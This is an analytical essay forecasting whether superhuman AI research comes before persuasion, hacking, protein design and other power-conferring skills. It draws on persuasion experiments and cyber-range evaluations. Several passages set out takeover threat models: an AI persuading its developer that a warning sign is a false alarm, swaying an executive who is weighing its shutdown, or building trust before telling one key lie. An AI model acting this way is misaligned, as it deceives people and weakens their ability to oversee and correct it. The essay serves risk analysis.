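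There are good reasons to distrust the views of both company researchers and academics. Company researchers have seen unreleased models and watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which need to impress investors. Academics don't have that incentive, but some participants thought that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage an academic's reputation, which may make academics too sceptical.

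The group was also far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found partly by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and partly through personal contacts and recommendations. People who study self-improving AI are more likely to expect it. The AI Impacts surveys have the opposite problem, because most of the thousands of researchers they reached had thought little about the question.

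The surveys also underrepresented industry researchers. In 2023, their share of respondents was 61% of their share of non-respondents. If people at AI companies expect faster automation than academics do, as the interviews suggest, the survey's forecasts for AI researchers are probably later than a representative sample's would have been.

### How much should the ranking count?

The ranking should count for very little against the hypothesis that AI will become superhuman at AI research first, mainly because AI Impacts compared AI research with truck driving, retail sales and surgery. An AI that could do those three jobs would change the economy, but the skills involved wouldn't help it take over a government. AI research could be the last of the four jobs to be automated and still be automated before skills that would help, such as persuasion, strategy and weapons research.

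Of the tasks in the survey, fixing a security flaw was the closest to a capability that confers power. Respondents expected AI to be able to do this within ten years, but to need 12 years to replicate a machine learning paper and 19 to write one. This is only slight evidence that hacking comes before AI research, because finding one flaw is much easier than being a superhuman hacker.

In 18 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held, participants worried that automated AI research would worsen other dangers from AI or bring them sooner. This is consistent with AI becoming skilled at research before it gains other dangerous skills. But the interviews don't settle the question either, because they were about AI research and participants weren't comparing it with hacking or persuasion.

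The survey answers also date from 2023, when respondents had never used an AI agent that could work on a research project for six days. Grace and colleagues report that forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected general AI by 2039 when asked that year, but by 2031 when asked in 2025. Many of the survey's respondents would probably give a much earlier date for AI researchers now, though they might also give earlier dates for other jobs.

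The experts' view of what makes research difficult deserves more weight. Researchers who disagreed about almost everything else in the interviews tended to think that AI would learn to carry out experiments before it learned to choose them. Tests in 2026 showed the same pattern. Superhuman AI research is therefore less likely to follow immediately after superhuman coding, which leaves more time for AI to gain another dangerous skill first.

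## Could superhuman persuasion come before superhuman AI research?

AI already beats champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing strangers' opinions in short text conversations, but AI agents still can't run a good research project on their own. In that narrow sense, superhuman persuasion has come first. There is much less evidence about the kinds of persuasion that would bring power, such as talking an executive into breaking the rules.

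### Altman's prediction

In October 2023 Sam Altman wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Altman didn't say what would count as superhuman persuasion. He didn't compare it with AI research either, so his prediction could come true even if AI mastered research before persuasion, as long as both came well before superhuman general intelligence.

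Two years later, Altman described a subtler worry to the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. If the whole world talks to one AI model that keeps learning from those conversations, he said, the model might gradually convince people of something without anybody intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

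An AI would need extraordinary skill to win over a hostile senator, but one that talks to hundreds of millions of people could matter by shifting each person's views slightly, which would take no more skill than a decent newspaper columnist has.

### Four bars

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes the persuasive ability of a median person, a median professional and the best humans from ability that is genuinely superhuman. Four similar bars help to sort the evidence:

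- Better than an average person: AI changes more minds than a randomly chosen adult would.
- Better than professionals: AI outdoes people who persuade for a living, such as salespeople and canvassers.
- Better than any human: AI outdoes the best person at each kind of persuasion. Linch's examples of the best include Henry Kissinger at diplomacy and Bill Clinton at discussing politics in person.
- Able to move people to costly actions: AI gets people to hand over their savings, leak a secret or risk their jobs.

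An AI could pass the fourth bar without passing the third. For example, a con artist may be able to empty a pensioner's bank account but lose every debate. The AI-research-first hypothesis is about outperforming the best humans, so it depends on the third bar, but the fourth is a better measure of power.

The superpower Bostrom described was social manipulation, which is broader than winning arguments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. Most experiments test something closer to persuasion.

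### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

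The human experts had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to spend about eight hours researching them. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
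| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points, compared only with AI in the same experiment |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but didn't become significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each debater and member of the public was. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. These individual estimates are rough because most people held fewer than 30 conversations, but a human who was far better than the AI would probably have stood out.

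### Speed or skill?

The AI answered in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters vanished.

Slowing the AI also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information than a person can type in the same time. At human speed, it was about as persuasive as a coached champion, which is not superhuman.

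That makes it unclear how AI would do in a spoken negotiation, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second. The experiment's rules may also have slowed people down, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. And everyone was talking to a stranger, whereas a trusted friend or doctor might be far more persuasive than the AI.

### From opinions to actions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give that charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and Claude raised an extra 21.3p.

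AI can also get people to sign petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Of the eight strategies, packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but was the worst for getting people to sign. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with the petition, and mostly got signatures from people who already supported it. So its victory over the debaters is weak evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to do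 something drastic.

The closest thing to a test of manipulation is a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which a criminal builds a relationship with the victim before asking for money. Prada (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* that participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and followed its request more often. That is worrying, although going along with a request in a study is much easier than sending a stranger your savings.

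### How AI got past ordinary people

AI's lead over people in persuasion is recent. A 2025 review of seven studies, cited in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), found that AI was on average about as persuasive as people.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people each debated GPT-4 or another person for ten minutes. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, gender, politics and a few other facts, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more with it were 81% higher than in a debate between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 wasn't clearly better than a human. The paper originally reported that the personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew this claim because of a calculation error. The information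 may have helped, but the experiment was too small to show it.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people paid to steer quiz takers towards particular answers. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice. Claude got them to choose the intended answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%). A second model, DeepSeek v3, was about as persuasive overall as the human persuaders.

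*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with campaign advertising. One question was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for cheaper tuition at state colleges. A conversation with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The AI had more time to make its case, so this doesn't show that its arguments were better. But an earlier study by some of the same researchers found no such advantage for an older Claude model.

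### What makes a model more persuasive?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models trained with ten times as much compute were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Giving the AI personal information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

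The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small open-source model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) also made small models much more persuasive with reinforcement learning in simulated conversations.

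Accuracy often fell. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use lots of information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But inventing facts didn't seem to be what made it persuasive. Another model told to make things up became less accurate but no more convincing.

These results suggest that an AI's persuasive skill depends heavily on whether someone trains it to persuade. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build automated researchers, and neither has announced a plan to build a superhuman persuader. But a political party or a criminal gang could cheaply train a small model to persuade people.

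### How long does it last?

Most of AI's effect on people's opinions fades within a year. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the 707-issue study kept 36 to 42% of the original change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which covered elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants after five to ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the fundraising experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

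### Which bars has AI passed?

| Bar | Has AI passed it? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better than an average person | Yes, in text conversations | An 8.2-point lead over random members of the public |
| Better than professionals | Yes, in short text conversations with strangers | Clear leads over canvassers on both opinions and donations |
| Better than any human | Probably, in fast written debates about policy, but unknown for diplomacy, speeches or long relationships | No debater or member of the public came out ahead of AI |
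| Able to move people to costly actions | Not shown | Petition signatures, donations of up to £1 and a simulated scam |

The models in these tests are no longer the best available, so AI may have passed more of these bars since.

If a 14-minute chat counts as persuasion, narrow tasks should count as AI research too. Claude Fable 5 has already beaten the human record for training a small image classifier. AI has therefore passed the best humans at narrow versions of both skills, but it hasn't been shown to match them at the full version of either.

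### Why persuasion might come early

An AI can finish a persuasive conversation in 15 minutes, while a research project may require months of consistent work. The AI also doesn't have to discover anything to persuade someone, because it can use published facts and arguments.

AI also has plenty of data to learn persuasion from. The internet is full of arguments, sales pitches and love letters, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Some of these people say when an argument has changed their mind.

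People may also be less guarded when they know they are talking to an AI. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many of them thought the AI's views were fixed and saw no point in trying to change them. This may not hold for every subject, since *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* concludes that its chatbots succeeded despite being seen as AI.

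AI could also become far more persuasive than any human. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that very charismatic people are rare outliers, like Olympic sprinters. If Bill Clinton were close to the natural limit of charm, we would expect many people to be nearly as charming. This is a good reason to doubt that any human has reached the limit of persuasiveness. But persuasion, unlike sprinting, requires someone else's cooperation, so even a perfect argument fails if the other person stops reading.

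### Why it might level off

People are harder to persuade when they distrust the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken economic belief with ChatGPT. A warning that ChatGPT was biased against their own party made it 28% less persuasive, and people argued back more. This is a weak defence, but the warning was only a short message, and years of hostile news coverage might do more.

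People also learn from experience when to distrust a persuader. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude started about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question. Once people were confident that it had argued for a wrong answer, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. There was no significant decline when Claude argued for correct answers. A manipulator might therefore tell the truth for a year so that people believe one important lie.

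People's attention is also scarce. Outside paid studies, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*.

Rivals can use the same technology to counter each other's persuasion. For example, if one party's AI wins over a voter, another party's AI can win the voter back. AI research is different because a competitor's discovery doesn't stop a lab's own training methods from working.

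Feedback is also noisy, unlike the result of a software test. Suppose one argument shifts opinion by 1 point more than another, but individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. A common rule of thumb for the number of conversations needed to detect the difference is:

conversations per argument = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

This gives 16 × 20², or 6,400 conversations for each argument. A popular chatbot could hold that many in minutes, but there are too few prime ministers for an AI to learn how to manipulate them this way.

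### Does persuasion bring power by itself?

Being persuasive doesn't bring much power without an audience. In the American part of the voter study, about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. But if a campaign invited a million voters to chat and the same share accepted as among the 8,000, it would get about 9,100 conversations. Even if one in twenty changed somebody's vote, the campaign would gain only about 460 votes, enough to decide a very close election but few others.

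Campaigns have started using AI to try to persuade voters. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that an AI assistant texted undecided voters before the state's 2026 Supreme Court election, offering to answer questions about Chris Taylor's record. Taylor won, but one election isn't enough to tell whether the messages helped. Tadepalli argues that if superhuman persuasion worked outside the laboratory, every campaign and intelligence agency could use it and we should see the results, but so far he sees no evidence of it. He thinks this is also a reason to be careful when judging AI's ability to do AI research, because success on tests may not carry over to the fuzzier parts of the job.

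A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a company could decide which positions its AI will and won't argue for. So persuasive AI might give more power to the companies that build it than to the campaigns that use it.

An AI could also concentrate on persuading a few important people, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027. The experiments provide little evidence about whether this would work. An executive deciding whether to shut down an AI may be suspicious of it and can ask colleagues for advice. But they may also have relied on the AI every day for a year, which none of the experiments reproduced.

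### Could a manipulator recruit its own researchers?

An AI that was excellent at manipulating people but poor at programming might still gain Bostrom's other superpowers by getting people to do the research. It might persuade investors to buy more chips, talented researchers to join its developer, and managers to work on the abilities it lacked.

An AI that persuaded people to help improve AI would speed up progress less than a superhuman AI researcher would. People can't work around the clock or copy themselves, and the best researchers are already trying hard to improve AI. By Greenblatt's formula for software progress, if the AI persuaded enough people to join that its developer had 50% more research labour, progress would be only about 1.25 times as fast. If it also persuaded investors to pay for 50% more chips, progress would be 1.5 times as fast. Persuading that many people and investors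 would be remarkable, but the speedup would be smaller than the one METR estimates for Anthropic's models, which are already improving about twice as fast as they used to.

Persuasion could make a bigger difference by removing obstacles. An AI might convince its developer that a warning sign was a false alarm, or help defeat a law that would make companies wait before using a new model for research. It wouldn't have to be the most persuasive speaker in history, because many of the people it had to convince would already want to go faster. An AI that was good at persuasion but still mediocre at research might therefore speed up the arrival of superhuman AI research.

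## Which other capabilities arrive with superhuman coding?

Hacking is the clearest example of a dangerous skill that comes with coding. AI can now break into a well-protected test network for a few hundred dollars, though AI agents still can't reliably run a good research project. Some biology comes with coding too, because AI can design proteins by writing programs. Forecasting, long-range strategy and robotics require many skills that AI doesn't learn from coding, so they are more likely to arrive separately.

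### What programmers and hackers have in common

Programming, hacking and AI research share skills, so an AI that gets better at these skills in one job should get better at them in the others. To fix a website that crashes whenever somebody uploads a very large photograph, a programmer reads somebody else's code, reproduces the crash and works out the cause. A hacker might start in the same way, but would then look for a way to exploit the fault. An AI researcher whose training run keeps failing has to diagnose the failure in the same way as the programmer. Each may need to work for hours with many different tools and notice when an approach isn't working.

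If shared skills were all that mattered, an AI that became better at coding would also become better at hacking and much of AI research, but not much better at diplomacy. Judging whether a rival government is bluffing, for example, uses few of the skills that coding does.

### Do all of AI's abilities rise together?

Something more general may also be involved. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical pattern behind this the general factor. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities somebody has.

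AI models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the same models, using a scale on which 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found that a single weighted sum of benchmark scores, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, captured about half of it. Every benchmark counted positively towards this sum. A second, much weaker pattern separated models that were good at working as agents from models that were good at vision and mathematics. The article calls this pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models were at one end and OpenAI's at the other.

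These correlations probably exaggerate how closely AI's abilities are linked. Among children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, even if its developers improved each skill separately. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. It also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the pattern look neater. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that one earlier study found a single factor, while another found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

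Epoch describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve everything at once, and it would be very hard to build an AI that excelled only at AI research. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and models improve at everything because customers want them to. A company could then build an AI that excelled only at AI research by neglecting other skills.

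Epoch saw Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. That evidence is weaker now, because Anthropic's models have since become very good at advanced mathematics. But Anthropic may have worked hard on mathematics to get there, so we still can't tell which world we are in.

Even a strong general factor wouldn't make every skill superhuman at the same time. Suppose all of AI's skills improve by 10 points a year, and AI is 10 points below the best human at AI research but 30 points below at diplomacy. It will match the best researcher in one year and the best diplomat in three. A model can also be very capable in one field and still get a low score on Epoch's overall index.

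### Did Anthropic train Mythos to hack?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted access largely because the model was so good at hacking. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn software flaws into working exploits and combine these into complete attacks.

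Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained Mythos to do this, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, sees the same pattern more widely.

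This is good evidence that hacking ability comes with coding ability, though outsiders can't check it. An AI company could avoid training a model to hack and still give it thousands of programming problems that involve security. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, as we would expect if progress in coding carries over to hacking at any company.

Mythos also got a perfect score on Cybench, about eight months earlier than Dean had forecast for AI 2027.

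### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI tests how well AIs can hack on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that the AIs try to take over. Its results changed a lot in 2026.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| When AISI reported the first success | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Security | Weak, with a route in that the designers planned | Strong, with no planned route in |
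| First model to succeed | Claude Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12 |
| Earlier models | Claude Opus 4.6 completed half of the 32 steps on average | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time |
| People defending the network | None | None |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete a cyber test called The Last Ones. A later version of Mythos completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder.

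The Zero Energy range was meant to be much harder. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing and building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

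The models received a goal but no instructions for reaching it. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do any of this in its earlier ranges. This sounds a lot like research, except that a hacker knows when an attack has worked. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such signal and treated failed experiments as important findings.

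Twelve successes out of twelve doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 80% would win all 12 runs about 7% of the time. The test was also easier than a real attack in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
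- The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was responding to the attack.
- The machines lacked recent security updates, and AISI had turned off one standard protection because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. Forgotten machines are often the easiest way into a real company, so some real networks may be easier to attack than Zero Energy. AISI also thinks the models could do better with a bigger budget or a person guiding them.

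In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested models on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra was a much better hacker than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite", though perhaps few people could either.

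AI has also improved at hacking and ordinary software work at similar rates. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its previous estimate was 8 months, and newer models have improved faster than either estimate predicted. In METR's measurements, the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months by November. The comparison is rough because AISI's estimate was for an 80% success rate and METR's for 50%, but we would expect similar rates if both kinds of work use the same skills.

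### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, passwords and payments secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

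The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so organisations will have to move to different cryptography rather than fix one faulty program. The newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, don't have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching to those standards several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. They told the US government about the weaknesses and said there was no immediate threat to the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings still unsettled markets that week.

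This looks like a case of mathematical skill turning into a capability that confers power. We don't know how much of the work the models did rather than the researchers. But two companies separately made such discoveries, so a third developer with similar models could probably make them too, and might not tell anyone.

### Has hacking become dangerous before AI research?

In September, OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical", the first time it had given any model that rating, according to OODA Loop. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model qualifies if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating for both Astra models.

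The low cost matters as much as the skill. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attacks, while no government could hire 6,000 skilled teams for that much.

So far, though, real-world attacks look more ordinary. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none exploit new weaknesses. Many of the attackers use cheap open models instead of the best ones. Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that at the start of November, experts had not yet seen attacks increase as fast as the number of flaws software makers were finding. The makers of Linux, for example, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

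Finding and fixing flaws faster helps defenders. But in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports an argument by the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, whereas a hospital's defensive agent might shut down the wrong machine. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

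AI research may also confer some power already, since the faster progress METR found at Anthropic could help the company pull ahead of its competitors. But Anthropic still needs hundreds of skilled people to turn Claude's work into better models, while one person could give GPT-6.2 Astra a hacking target and leave it to work overnight. So hacking probably reached a level that confers power before AI research did, at least for people who can use the best models without safeguards.

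It is less certain that AI already hacks better than the best humans. The cryptographic weaknesses are the best evidence that it does in some areas, because they had always been there and neither company mentions anyone finding them earlier. Stealthy attacks on organisations with alert defenders remain a harder test.

### Designing proteins with code

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and many medicines are proteins that stick to a particular target in the body. Biologists usually design new proteins with specialised AI. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, general-purpose models designed them by reasoning and writing code. For one target, a model first suggested how a new protein might fit against it, then wrote programs to explore shapes that would allow that fit.

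凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to stick to five targets, and that OpenAI had 322 of them tested in a laboratory. Of these, 35 (10.9%) worked, with at least one success for every target. RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, though the two figures come from different experiments. Specialised models helped GPT-6.2 by filling in the chemical sequences and picking the candidates to test.

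The GPT-6 models did better when they had an existing protein to start from. They redesigned parts of six nanobodies, which are small relatives of antibodies, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound to their targets. In a computer test of protein design, OpenAI's latest internal model got 43.7% of designs right, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below it. So a general model may already be better than a well-known specialist model at part of protein design.

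Before a protein that sticks to its target can become a medicine, somebody has to make it in quantity, check that it doesn't harm healthy cells and test it on patients. Each step takes equipment, materials and time, and a lot depends on skills that experienced laboratory staff never write down, such as recognising that a dish of cells looks unhealthy. An AI that designs a hundred times as many proteins will mostly lengthen the queue at the laboratory, unless its designs are also much more likely to work.

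The same limits apply to weapons. An AI could become superhuman at biological design soon after coding and still depend on people or machines to make anything. Automated laboratories that an AI could operate through code would weaken these limits, but somebody would first have to build and supply them.

### Forecasting, strategy and robots

Coding helps with forecasting when there are data to analyse. An AI can download fifty years of election results and build a statistical model in minutes. Coding helps much less with a question like whether two rival generals will make peace, which has few precedents. An AI also has to wait months or years to learn whether its forecasts were right, unless it practises on past events it hasn't read about.

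AI seems to forecast almost as well as the best humans. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that top human forecasters still beat the best AI on ForecastBench, its contest between people and AI. It projected that AI would catch up around November 2026 if the trend continued, with a wide margin of error. AI might therefore become superhuman at forecasting at about the same time as at coding, though its coding ability probably wouldn't be the main reason.

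Long-range strategy looks further away. AI is still far behind top human players at the hardest setting of Slay the Spire, and it did badly on long research projects in the shadow evaluations. Zero Energy required hours of planning but had no opponent, whereas a general or a prime minister faces opponents who notice a plan and change their own. Go also has an opponent who adapts, and AI has been superhuman at it since AlphaGo beat the world's best players a decade ago. But that skill was useless for anything else, so an AI that is good at strategy games may not be good at political strategy.

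Robots need control software, which AI can write and test in simulation. They also need hands sensitive enough to hold an egg without breaking it, and practice in real places, which no simulation reproduces exactly. Progress in robotics has not closely tracked progress in AI coding. Google began working on driverless cars in 2009, and its offshoot Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, before AI could write much useful software. AI has become better at coding since then, but robots still cannot do most manual jobs.

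### Could an AI excel only at AI research?

The evidence points to a bundle of capabilities that depend heavily on coding. The timings below are rough judgements.

| Capability | What it needs besides coding | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Stealth, and a way round alert defenders | Before or with superhuman coding |
| Breaking cryptography | Advanced mathematics | Before or with superhuman coding |
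| The engineering side of AI research | Chips to run experiments | With superhuman coding |
| Research taste | Judgement about which ideas are worth testing | After superhuman coding |
| Designing proteins | Knowledge of biology and laboratory results to learn from | Soon after superhuman coding |
| Forecasting | Judgement about events with few precedents | Possibly about the same time, but mostly for other reasons |
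| Long-range strategy | Practice against people who adapt | Probably later |
| Robotics | Machines and physical practice | On its own timetable |

Persuasion isn't in the bundle, but it may come early anyway, because AI already beats champion debaters in short written conversations.

An AI that is superhuman at AI research but poor at hacking is not realistic. To build one, a company would have to teach an AI to understand unfamiliar code, test its own hypotheses and keep working for days, without the AI becoming able to use those skills on somebody else's network. An AI that is superhuman at AI research but mediocre at diplomacy, military strategy or manual work is much more plausible, because those skills overlap less with coding and feedback on them is worse.

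Companies could still make a model look less versatile than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A customer whose request is refused might conclude that the model lacks the skill. But AISI's tests with the safeguards switched off show that such safeguards don't remove it. A spy who stole a model that was superhuman at AI research and disabled its safeguards would probably get superhuman hacking ability too.

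## If AI research skill comes first, how soon would other capabilities follow?

Other capabilities could follow within months, because an AI that is superhuman at AI research could help build AI that is superhuman at other things. Superhuman hacking would probably arrive no later than superhuman AI research, so the capabilities still to come would mainly be persuasion, biology, robotics and strategy. They would follow soon if AI sped up AI research a lot, but take longer if they depend on processes that faster research can't speed up, such as growing cells.

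### A model of AI improving AI

Economists often describe the software feedback loop with a short formula, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

growth rate of software ∝ L^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of AI software. If S doubles, a company needs half as much compute to train a model of the same ability. L is the amount of research labour, and λ is the return to more of it. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve software twice as fast, but λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as software improves.

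While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, better software lets the same chips run more or better researchers. The simplest assumption is that L then grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, which is 87% as long if λ − β is 0.2 and 115% as long if it is −0.2.

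These small differences add up. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold.

| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
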